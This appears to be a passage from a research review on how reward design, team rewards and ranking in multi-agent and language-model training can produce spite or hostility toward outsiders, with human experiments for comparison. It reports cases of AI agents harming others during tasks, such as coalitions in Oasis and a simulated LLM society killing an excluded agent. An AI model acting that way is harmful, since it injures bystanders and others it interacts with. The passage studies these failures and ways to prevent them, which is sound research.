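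Each participant could then pay to "burn" the others' money but could not take any of it. The price varied between sessions, from 0.02 units per unit burned, the same as for the fining beam, to 0.25. Still, 62.5% of participants burned some money, and the average participant had 48.7% of their earnings burned. Explaining the rules aloud and excluding people who seemed to have misunderstood them made little difference to the overall result.

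Participants' choice of whose money to burn fits a dislike of inequality. Richer people lost more, and among the poorer participants who burned others' money, about four-fifths never destroyed more of one person's money than of a richer person's.

The model fits the response to price less well. Someone who feels no guilt and is behind two of the three others should burn a richer person's money if α exceeds about 0.06 at the lowest price (0.02) and 1.5 at the highest (0.25). Far fewer people should therefore burn money at the highest price than at the lowest. The average amount burned fell at the highest price, but the share of people who burned anything did not detectably vary with price.

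Disadvantaged participants burned money that their victims had received through the arbitrary advantage more heavily than money their victims had won by betting, while advantaged participants did the opposite. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that some advantaged participants expected others to burn their money and retaliated in advance.

*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) removed the inequality. Forty students in Tilburg were paired for eight or ten rounds and earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. The number of advertisements varied randomly, so both members of a pair could expect the same earnings. After each round, each member could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's money without paying or gaining anything.

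When participants could see exactly how much their partner had destroyed, 8.5% of decisions destroyed money. In the other treatment, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, up to €1.60, which partly hid what participants had done, and 39.4% of decisions destroyed money. People with low earnings, who could expect to be behind, did not destroy noticeably more than the rest. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, although they acknowledge that participants might have wanted to be ahead or expected their partner to attack.

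They attribute the low rate in the open treatment to fear of retaliation rather than kindness. If they are right, someone who watched only that treatment would have badly underestimated the rate among similar people who could hide what they did. But with only 20 pairs, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Later experiments confirm that such destruction is common. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies, with 24,086 participants in total, and found that people destroyed others' money in about 30% of cases where they could. The average was 23% in money-burning games like Zizzo and Oswald's, but 34% in games that give both players equal endowments. People therefore destroy money even when there is no unfair gap to close, but the games differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that equality causes destruction.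 Across all the studies, people the experimenters had put at a disadvantage did not reliably destroy more than others.

### Rewards that never favor destruction

A designer who wants some concern for fairness without leveling down can keep guilt and set envy to zero. Harming a richer agent then brings no benefit, and harming a poorer one increases the penalty. Another option is the weighted sum of own and others' rewards described earlier, which *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) used in place of McKee and colleagues' penalty. Neither coefficient in the sum is negative when the angle is between 0° and 90°, so lowering anyone's reward cannot by itself raise the utility.

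The economists Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), propose a model that also gives extra weight to the person who is worst off. Its basic form, without reciprocity, is

utility = (1 − g) × own reward + g × [q × lowest reward + (1 − q) × total reward]

Here g is the weight on the group, and q divides that weight between the lowest reward, called the *maximin* term, and the total, called the *efficiency* term. Both g and q lie between 0 and 1. Destroying someone's reward lowers the total and cannot raise the lowest reward, so leveling down never increases this utility. Taking from a richer agent can still increase it if a poorer one gains.

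The table applies each rule to the choice above, with one partner and no smoothing. The agent can leave the rewards at 4 for itself and 10 for its partner, or give up 1 of its own reward to destroy 6 of its partner's, which leaves them with 3 and 4 respectively.

| Training reward | Leave at 4 and 10 | Destroy, giving 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 4 | 3 |
| Envy, α = 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 45° target, k = 0.2, degrees | −0.6 | 1.4 |
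| 45° target, k = 0.2, radians | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Guilt only, β = 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Weighted sum at 45° | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| Charness and Rabin, g = q = 0.5 | 6.5 | 4 |

Only envy and the 45° target angle favor destroying others' rewards. Guilt and the weighted sum avoid this, but both have drawbacks. A guilty agent that is behind behaves exactly like a selfish one, because guilt adds no penalty for being exploited. Guilt also needs to be widespread in the group, and it helped only slightly in Harvest. The weighted sum at 45° prevents leveling down by ignoring equality entirely, so an agent is indifferent between 7 points each and a split of 13 and 1.

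The maximin term responds when the poorest agent's reward changes, but it gives the other agents little information. An action that helps the second-poorest agent, for example, leaves the lowest reward unchanged. Learning could therefore stall as in the weak-link game, where extra effort often made no difference. The efficiency term helps, but it brings back the credit assignment problem of a team reward.

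All of these alternatives also remove the immediate incentive to police others that envy provides. An efficient agent should still fine an over-harvester if the fine would save more than the 51 points it destroys, as it easily could by protecting a large patch early in an episode. But the agent would have to learn this from apples that appear much later, whereas envy makes the fine worthwhile at once.

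### Making destruction expensive

A designer can instead keep envy and weaken the beam. Suppose the agent still loses 1 point when it hits a target, but the hit destroys D of the target's points, and the target's lead is larger than D. In a group of five with α = 5 and everyone else ahead of the agent, the hit is worthwhile only if D is greater than 4.8. If D is 4 or less, no envy weight makes it worthwhile, because the agent's own lost point puts it further behind the others. If only the target is ahead, the hit is worthwhile at α = 5 when D is greater than 1.8, so a weaker beam could still let agents punish a lone over-harvester in some cases.

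This calculation doesn't fully apply to people. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, the number of people who burned others' money did not clearly fall even when they had to pay a quarter of the amount they destroyed. Karakostas and colleagues found that a cost made destruction less frequent in money-burning and joy-of-destruction games but did not reduce the average share of the available money destroyed. Across the full set of games, the cost had no detectable effect.

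Agents trained on a fixed reward formula should respond more predictably to penalties for harming others, provided the designer has found every way to do harm at little loss of reward. In Harvest, an envious agent without a beam could still strip the patch a rival depends on, gaining a point for every apple it takes. Removing the beam also prevents agents from using fines to deter over-harvesting, and it leaves the envy term unchanged. If the agents later train in a game with a button like the one in Take apples, the same reward will favor pressing it.

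## Shared team rewards and agents outside the team

The rewards described so far apply the same rule to every other agent. A team reward covers only teammates, so an agent can be fully prosocial within its team and still be selfish or spiteful toward everyone else. OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is a large and well-documented example.

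### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which five copies of one neural network controlled a team's five heroes. The network learned mostly by playing against itself. Because a win comes only at the end of a long game, the designers also rewarded events that usually lead to a win. For example, a hero earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost 1 point for dying.

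The designers then changed these raw rewards in two ways. First, they made teammates share. If hero i earns ρᵢ and its team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

The parameter τ, called *team spirit*, controls how much the heroes share their rewards. At τ = 0 each hero keeps the reward it earns, and at τ = 1 all five split the total equally.

Second, they subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward, because only one team can win, so anything that helps one team hurts the other. With this change, the rewards of all ten heroes always sum to zero, so two teams can't both score well by gathering gold and leaving each other alone.

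Team spirit started at 0.3 and rose to 1 over the ten months of training. In a second, shorter run, Berner and colleagues began raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days, and the agents became as skilled as the originals even though team spirit never reached 1. They started low to ease the credit assignment problem while the agents were still learning to fight. In small experiments, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later in training but did not test this.

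Together, the two changes determine how much each hero's reward depends on everyone else's. The table expresses them as social weights, scaled so that the hero's own raw reward has a weight of 1.

| Team spirit | Each teammate | Each opponent | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

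As team spirit rises, a hero's own reward gets less weight, while the subtraction for the enemies' rewards stays the same. The weight on opponents therefore becomes more negative relative to the weight on the hero's own reward. At full team spirit, a copy of the same network has a relative weight of 1 as a teammate and −1 as an opponent.

### Paying to make the other team lose

Suppose a hero gives up 1 raw point to make an opponent lose 3. The enemy average falls by 0.6, which adds 0.6 to the reward of every hero on the team. Team spirit determines how the 1-point loss is split between that hero and its teammates.

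| Team spirit | Change for the hero that pays | Change for each teammate | Change for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | +0.60 | +2 |
| 0.3 | −0.16 | +0.54 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.50 | +2 |
| 0.8 | +0.24 | +0.44 | +2 |
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +2 |

The ten heroes together lose 4 raw points in every row. The hero does better by refusing when team spirit is below 0.5 and by accepting the 1-point loss when it is above 0.5, because its teammates then bear enough of the loss that its own share is less than the 0.6 it receives. Making this hero more generous toward its teammates therefore makes it more willing to give up its own points to harm the other side.

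This is good play in Dota 2, because neither team can gain by cooperating with the other. It would be a problem if it carried over to a game where both teams could do well. Berner and colleagues tested their agents only in Dota 2, where hurting the enemy and trying to win lead to much the same behavior, so their results don't show whether the network had learned to value the enemy's loss for its own sake. Selecting agents by win rate can create similar pressure to harm opponents, even without the subtraction.

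### Hostility and indifference

A team is *hostile* to outsiders if it puts a negative weight on their reward, and *indifferent* if the weight is zero. The table compares both with a team that gives outsiders' reward the same weight as its own. Each entry is the change in the team's shaped score.

| What the team does | Hostile (−1) | Indifferent (0) | Inclusive (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 to destroy 3 of outsiders' points | +2 | −1 | −4 |
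| Destroys 3 of outsiders' points for free | +3 | 0 | −3 |
| Gains 1 by an act that costs outsiders 3 | +4 | +1 | −2 |
| Pays 1 to give outsiders 3 | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An indifferent team never gives up reward to hurt anyone, but it will take any action that increases its reward, however much that harms a bystander. When harming a bystander benefits the team, it behaves exactly like a hostile team. The two can be told apart only when the harm brings the team no other benefit, so a test for hostility has to include such situations.

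A single measure of altruism can hide an agent's hostility toward others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a scale like the social weight and assumes that an agent's level of altruism is the same toward everyone. A hero at full team spirit gives a weight of 1 to each of its four teammates and −1 to each of its five opponents, for an average of about −0.11. This is close to 0, the value for a selfish agent, even though the hero is not indifferent to any of the nine.

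### Coalitions that leave someone out

Berner and colleagues briefly tried choosing team spirit at random for each game and telling the network its value, but they saw no benefit and stopped. Baker (2020) built a method on this kind of randomization in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. In each training episode, agents fall into random groups and share random, never negative, fractions of their rewards within them. Each agent receives only a noisy reading of who shares with whom, and is told how noisy that reading is. An agent that is unsure whether another agent shares rewards with it has to watch how the other behaves. Baker tested the trained agents with all sharing switched off.

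In Baker's experiments with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish pairs learned to always defect. Pairs trained with random reward sharing and uncertainty about their partners learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never appeared when agents were trained to share rewards equally and told exactly who their partners were. In a three-agent version, agents trained with random sharing and uncertainty also learned to treat a stranger according to how they had seen it treat others.

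Cooperation in larger groups can exclude some agents. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent that isn't chosen back loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing on average. Baker's agents formed lasting pairs, which always leaves at least one of the five without a partner.

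The exclusion was violent in Oasis, a physics simulation with three agents and enough food for two. Agents earn 1 point for each step they stay alive and lose many points when they die. They can attack one another, and a dead agent returns after 100 steps. Deaths among selfish agents were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with random sharing earned more on average and died less often, but with high uncertainty up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, because the other two had learned to keep it away from the food.

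No agent in Oasis ever had a negative weight on another's reward, and during testing each agent's only objective was its own survival. Scarcity was enough to make attacking the outsider worthwhile. Macé and colleagues suggest that training with group structure and scarce resources could also select for a lasting spite toward outsiders. Oasis has both conditions, but the attackers benefited so directly that it is unclear whether such spite had formed. With enough food for three, an indifferent coalition should stop attacking, so continued attacks would suggest hostility.

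Baker also mentions, without giving details, that agents learned to track reputations much more reliably when training included negative shares. If that result holds up, removing all hostility from training could make agents worse at recognizing whom to trust.

### Fixed teams in a social dilemma

Teams can also treat outsiders better than their rewards require. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided 30 agents into equal teams and rewarded each agent with its team's average. Each agent's reward therefore gave teammates a social weight of 1 and outsiders a weight of 0. In each round, an agent met a partner equally likely to come from any team. The agent saw the partner's team but not the partner's identity, then chose whether to give up 1 point to give the partner a benefit b.

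Helping an outsider always loses the team a point. With five teams of six, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. They defected against outsiders at b = 2, as expected, but learned to cooperate with them too at b = 5.

Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent that doesn't know its partner's team should cooperate only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2/(b + 1). At b = 5 this is 1/3, and the actual chance was 1/5, so they describe the agents as cooperating despite an incentive to defect. But their calculation assumes that teammates who meet split their rewards, while an agent that helps an outsider bears the full loss alone. Under the reward they actually used, the team shares both the rewards and the loss, which lowers the minimum chance to 1/b. At b = 5 this equals the actual chance of 1/5, so an agent that treated everyone alike would lose nothing by always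 cooperating.

The agents could still have earned a little more by defecting only against outsiders. In later work, Radke and colleagues suggest that the strong reward for cooperating with teammates may have influenced how agents treated everyone. If so, the cooperation with outsiders was a side effect of how these agents learned, and agents that learned to distinguish the teams more sharply might stop cooperating with them.

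They also trained six agents in Cleanup, with eight runs for each arrangement. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than a single team of six, and far more than six selfish agents. In the single team, typically four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. With smaller teams, two cleaned and four picked. When there were three teams of two, two of the teams each had one cleaner, who shared in its teammate's apples, and both members of the third team picked. The third team benefited from the others' cleaning but had no reason to damage it, as one would expect if agents are indifferent to other teams.

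### Counting outsiders in the reward

The obvious remedy for hostility or indifference toward outsiders is to include them in the reward. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) gives each agent a mixture of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. It calls the three proportions, which sum to 1, the agent's *credo*. The table shows four mixtures from the paper's Cleanup experiments and the social weights that follow from them. The experiments used three teams of two agents, with eight runs per mixture.

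| Own / team / everyone | Weight on teammate | Weight on each outsider | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 | 1 | 230 |
| 0.2 / 0 / 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 306 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 / 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 250 |

Agents with no concern for outsiders earned almost as much as the best group. This result is weak evidence of how they would treat outsiders in other environments, because apples in Cleanup grow for everyone, so a team that cleans for itself also helps outsiders. The best mixture gives every other agent a weight of 0.4, close to the 0.5 that worked best in the Cleanup experiments described earlier.

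Adding a small share of everyone's reward to an agent's team reward can leave it with too little incentive to help outsiders. Radke and colleagues also tested five teams of five in their Prisoner's Dilemma. At a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, helping a known outsider is worthwhile when the agent weights that outsider's reward at more than 0.2 times its own. If the agent's reward mixes its team's average with the average of all 25 agents, the 25-agent average must make up more than 56% of the mixture, because its weight is divided among the whole population.

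These experiments tested whether a wider reward improves cooperation. They did not test whether it reduces hostility, because no agent started with a negative weight on another's reward. A negative weight is harder to overcome. Suppose a designer replaced part of OpenAI Five's reward, at full team spirit, with the average raw reward of all ten heroes. Once that average made up half of the reward, a team would no longer gain by giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of the enemy's. But it would still gain from harming opponents at no loss to itself until the average made up two-thirds. Any bystander left out of the average would still have zero weight.

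### People and language models in groups

People favor their own group even when the grouping is meaningless. In the classic minimal-group task, as *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes it, experimenters assign participants to groups at random and ask them to divide resources between two recipients. Participants often give more to the member of their own group, though not necessarily out of hostility toward the other recipient.

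Macé and colleagues write that few people have a general desire to seriously harm others. They think the desire to harm outsiders is more common and played a large role in historical genocides and war crimes. One theory of its origin, *parochial altruism*, holds that generosity within the group and hostility toward outsiders evolved together. As *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) summarizes it, neither trait could have survived alone, but groups that cooperated internally had an advantage in conflicts. The hero that starts to sacrifice its own reward for an enemy's loss as its team spirit rises similarly combines the two traits.

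Researchers have recently tested groups of language-model agents, again mostly through prompts rather than trained team rewards. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) had two teams of three play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They report that two of three models cooperated most when agents played both teammates and rivals and were told to seek a high group score. Cooperation among teammates could raise this average by itself, because six of the 15 matches in the combined tournament were between teammates, compared with none of the nine in the rivals-only tournament. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents treated rivals better. They also measured cooperation in the first round of each match, but they hid the opponent's group in that round.

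Group loyalty can also affect what agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents playing assigned characters accepted wrong answers much more often from peers with a similar identity. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a more extreme case, a single episode in a simulated society with scarce resources. Although its members had been prompted to be moral, a coalition of agents ignored an outsider's offers to hunt together, then killed the outsider after another agent had weakened it.

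The largest of these tests separates the effect of a group label from the effect of experience. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two arbitrary groups and had them play ten rounds of a point-sharing game. Each agent then divided 10 points between a member of its own group and an outsider. In one version it had to give away all the points, and in the other it could keep some. Chen measured favoritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider.

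| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by history, free | Added by history, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Group labels mattered much less once giving reduced the giver's own payoff, and what the agents had seen their group do mattered more. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. When the groups in the invented history treated each other equally, favoritism almost disappeared. When the agent's own group favored the other side, all fifteen OpenAI models favored outsiders. Eleven of the fifteen also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, so individual behavior could outweigh the label too.

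These agents were choosing whom to help, and none had to give anything up to hurt an outsider, so their favoritism could reflect indifference as well as hostility. Even impartiality depended on the setting. GPT-6 Astra divided its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after playing with other agents, but it responded strongly to an invented history in which each group favored its own members. A developer who watched only the live games would have missed this.

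## Ranking, zero-sum self-play and scoring by absolute return

OpenAI Five's reward function put a negative weight on opponents' rewards. A developer can create the same incentive without changing the reward by keeping the agents that rank highest. An agent can then raise its rank either by earning more or by making its rivals earn less.

### How relative scores pay for harm

Suppose one agent has 10 points and its rival has 11. The first agent can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the rival's, which leaves them with 9 and 6. This makes the agent worse off by 1 point under an *absolute objective*, which depends only on its own return, but better off under a *relative objective*, such as rank, win rate or margin of victory, because it moves from 1 point behind to 3 points ahead.

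The incentive weakens in larger populations if the developer scores each agent by its own return minus the average return of the others. With N agents, destroying D of one rival's points lowers that average by D / (N − 1), so an agent that loses 1 point by doing this raises its score only if D is greater than N − 1. The table shows how the score changes for the act above and for a hit with the fining beam from Cleanup and Harvest.

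| Agents in the population | Pay 1 to destroy 5 | Pay 1 to destroy 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | +49 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +24 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +11.5 |
| 6 | 0 | +9 |
| 11 | −0.5 | +4 |
| 51 | −0.9 | 0 |

This scoring method gives every other agent a social weight of −1 / (N − 1) in a population of N agents. The milder act leaves an agent's score unchanged in a population of six and lowers it in larger ones, but using the beam raises the score in any population smaller than 51.

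The effect on rank is less predictable because it depends on which agents have similar scores. If 100 agents with 8 points each join the original pair, the act still moves the first agent from second place to first. If those 100 agents have 9.5 points each, the same act drops it from second place to 101st. A large population therefore doesn't remove the incentive when only a few agents are competing for the top places.

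Relative scoring can also ruin a game that selfish agents could have played well. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that scoring by the difference in payoffs makes any two-player game zero-sum, since one player's lead is the other's deficit. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, joint hunting pays 2 each, foraging pays 1, and hunting alone pays −4. If a player's score is its lead over its partner, the game becomes:

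| Player's choice | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 0 | −5 |
| Forage | +5 | 0 |

Foraging is now the dominant strategy. Selfish agents could have kept hunting together, because an agent that stopped would lose a point. But its partner would lose 6, so an agent that maximizes its lead will always stop.

The damage from relative scoring depends on the game. It doesn't change play in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish agents defect anyway. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also argue against assuming that zero-sum thinking always hurts the thinker. They mainly study *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, and construct games in which two players who follow it both earn more than they would at any Nash equilibrium. This result gives little support for ranking, because a maximin player is cautious about its own payoff and doesn't try to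 lower anyone else's.

### Spite in small populations

Evolutionary theorists studied the same incentive long before anyone trained agents this way. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. The original concept assumed an infinite population. Schaffer (1988) extended it to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* and found that a player using a stable strategy acts to raise its own payoff and lower its competitors'. He called this "spiteful" behavior and showed that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) notes that, in two-player games, Schaffer's stable strategies are the same as the symmetric pure-strategy equilibria of the game in which each player maximizes its lead over the other.

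In this theory, "spiteful" describes what the strategy does and doesn't require the player to want anything. Selection could therefore produce spiteful behavior without producing spite as Macé and colleagues define it.

*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006) models N agents divided into separate games of n players each. A new strategy spreads if the agent using it earns more than the average of all the others. That agent can affect only the n − 1 others in its own game, who make up a fraction (n − 1) / (N − 1) of the agents in that average. Spite is strongest when everyone plays in one game, because the fraction is then 1. With very many separate games, the fraction is close to 0, and an agent can do well only by raising its own payoff.

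Ireland's condition gives a minimum population for hunting to resist foraging in the Stag Hunt. Suppose everyone hunts in pairs and one agent switches to foraging. It earns 1, its partner earns −4, and everyone else earns 2. With six agents, the other five average 0.8, less than the forager earns, so foraging spreads. With eight agents, the others average about 1.14, more than the forager earns, so foraging doesn't spread.

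Ireland gives a starker example with four players in two pairs. One player adopts a destructive strategy that leaves it with −1 and its partner with −10, while both players in the other pair earn 2. The other three players average −2, so the player using the strategy scores above their average, even though two of them do much better.

Ireland's remedy lets a strategy spread only if its user's payoff is at least zero, which blocks the player who earned −1. A developer could similarly refuse to copy any agent whose own return falls below a threshold, but some harmful strategies would still pass. If the player had earned 1 instead of −1, it would have given up 1 point to destroy 12 of its partner's, and its strategy would still spread under the rule.

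Harming rivals can also benefit people whose payoffs are not being compared. When the players in Ireland's model are firms choosing how much to produce for one shared market, selection for relative profit raises output until the price falls to the cost of production. This eliminates the firms' profits and benefits their customers, who pay less.

A large population protects against spite only when each agent is compared with the whole population. The *replicator dynamic*, a standard model of selection, makes a strategy more common when it earns more than the population average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) explain in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that this model rules out the evolution of spite, so they propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes. In training, if a developer copies the winner of each match over the loser, every comparison involves only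 two agents. Giving up 1 point to destroy 5 of the opponent's then helps an agent survive, however large the population is.

### Other ways training could select for spite

Macé and colleagues list ranking as one example of a broader mechanism and describe three others. They also suggest changes to training that address each of them:

- *Spite as a direct proxy for reward.* If harming others is the best way to score well, a preference for harming them will score well too. A developer can select agents on absolute performance, or replace zero-sum games with tasks that build the same abilities.
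- *Spite as a commitment device.* Other agents may give way to an agent that they believe would accept heavy losses in a conflict. A developer can remove games such as Chicken, in which one player's aggression makes it less worthwhile for the other to be aggressive.
- *Spite learned from people.* A model that imitates people who retaliate with no benefit to themselves may adopt their motive. A developer can give clearer instructions to the people who provide demonstrations and filter the data.
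- *Spite from other generalization failures.* An agent may extend a useful habit of punishing too far. A developer can search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful responses to them.

They also propose adding a prosocial term to the training objective to counteract any part of it that rewards spite.

Selecting on absolute return doesn't address the commitment mechanism. Suppose that in Chicken both players get 3 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A selfish player yields if it expects the other to dare. A spiteful player with a social weight below −1/4 dares regardless, because yielding to a player who dares would give that opponent 4. If a selfish opponent recognizes this, it yields, and the spiteful player earns 4, whereas two yielding players would earn 3 each. Selecting on absolute return would then favor the spiteful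 player.

This advantage shrinks as the strategy becomes common, because two such players earn nothing against each other. It also depends on the opponent being able to recognize the spiteful player. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection does not favor preferences about others when nobody can observe those preferences.

Their evidence for overextended punishment comes from people. A review they cite found that people deciding how harshly to punish give more weight to the severity of the offense than to whether the punishment will deter anyone. The desire for revenge may have evolved because it deterred attacks, but people also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, when deterrence is impossible.

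Macé and colleagues see risks in their proposals. Developers are unlikely to adopt changes that make their systems noticeably less capable. Some zero-sum training may also be useful for safety, as in *debate*, where two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. An AI system that shares human values might also get worse deals from hostile rivals if they see it as less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how the system was trained or may have already committed to a strategy. Overall, they judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

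### Ranking agents that never meet

Selecting agents by absolute return is easy when a developer controls the whole training process, but public competitions usually need a winner. Caspar Oesterheld discusses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. In a typical tournament, people submit strategies for a game such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every strategy plays every other, and the organizers rank the strategies by total score.

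Oesterheld imagines adding an occasional chance to take 100 points from an opponent without giving anything up or being detected. A participant who cares only about total points has no reason to use it, but one who cares about rank always does, because the loss might push the opponent below them. They would even give up a few points for the opportunity.

Paying participants in proportion to their points would remove this incentive, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. People would earn money just for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the competition under gambling law. Also, much of the reward for winning is prestige, which organizers can't hand out in proportion to points.

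His solution is to split the participants randomly into two groups. Each strategy plays only against strategies from the other group, and the organizers rank it only against strategies from its own. If a strategy in group A lowers a group B opponent's score by 100 points, the ranking in group A doesn't change. If it gives up even a few of its own points to do this, it can only hurt its own rank.

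The split makes the results less informative. With 40 participants, a full tournament tests each strategy against 39 opponents, while an even split tests it against 20 (the article says 19). This loss of precision matters less as the number of participants grows. But the incentive for spite also tends to be weaker in a large tournament, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. As Oesterheld points out, a large field doesn't help if only two participants have a realistic chance of winning and their strategies can recognize each other.

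Participants also have a reason to submit spiteful strategies again if they expect outsiders to make their own comparisons. If the organizers publish the strategies, anyone can run a full tournament and announce a different winner. If they publish only the scores, readers may compare them across groups. Publishing only the two rankings would make such comparisons harder, but it would also hide near-ties. A close second would look the same as a distant one, which might encourage participants to choose risky strategies. Ranking encourages gambling even without spite. In Oesterheld's example, a strategy with a 10% chance of 100 points and first place, and a 90% chance of nothing, can be more attractive than a reliable 90 points and a place in the middle.

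Two strategies from the same group must never appear in the same match, so a five-player game such as Cleanup needs at least five groups. With 40 participants in five groups, each would be ranked against only seven others. The method also assumes that nothing carries over between matches. If opponents keep learning, a strategy could teach them to treat its rivals badly.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

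In a strictly zero-sum game, switching from relative to absolute scoring does not change an agent's incentives. If one player's return is r, the other's is −r, so the first player's lead is r − (−r) = 2r, and maximizing the return also maximizes the lead. Oesterheld's split has the same limit. It removes the rank benefit of an opponent's loss, but an agent in such a game still cannot gain a point unless its opponent loses one.

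A prosocial reward doesn't help much either. With a social weight of w, the agent's utility is r + w × (−r), or (1 − w) × r. For any w below 1, the agent prefers the same outcomes as a selfish agent. At w = 1, its utility is always zero, so it has nothing to learn from. To reward anything other than the opponent's loss, the designer has to change the game so that both players can do well or badly together.

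This limits what one can learn from two well-known systems that DeepMind built in the late 2010s. One learned to play a video game version of Capture the Flag through *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and replaces the worse-scoring ones with copies of the better ones. Agents that were less likely to win copied the networks of stronger agents, along with their internal rewards, which set how many points an agent received for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Selecting agents by wins could therefore change how much agents were rewarded for each event, including those that harmed opponents.

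DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind trained it in a league of current agents and saved copies of earlier ones. Some agents, called exploiters, trained to beat other members of the league. Training against exploiters made the main agents harder to exploit.

Both games have a winner and a loser, so a player's own result determines the opponent's, and selecting on absolute return instead of win rate would have made no real difference. The choice would matter in a mixed-motive game such as Harvest. A developer who copies whichever agent earned more in a shared match favors agents that damage the others. If the developer instead tests all candidates against a separate set of opponents and copies the highest earners, damaging others helps an agent get copied only when it also increases the agent's own return, as firing did in Gathering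 when apples were scarce.

### Language models trained to win

*Self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, is now also a way to improve reasoning in language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, receiving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each and used no mathematics problems or other reasoning exercises.

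The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base across eight reasoning benchmarks still rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The same model reached 39.7% when it was trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. Models that had already received more training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went from 60.4% to 61.8%.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expanded this approach by having a language model write new zero-sum games. After automatic checks, they had 29 families of games with 336 variants. Smaller models first learned to imitate the self-play of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and then trained by self-play themselves. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models imitated Qwen3-32B's answers to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. The table gives average scores across 13 benchmarks,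 in percent.

| Model | Before | After imitating non-game reasoning | After imitating game play | After self-play as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

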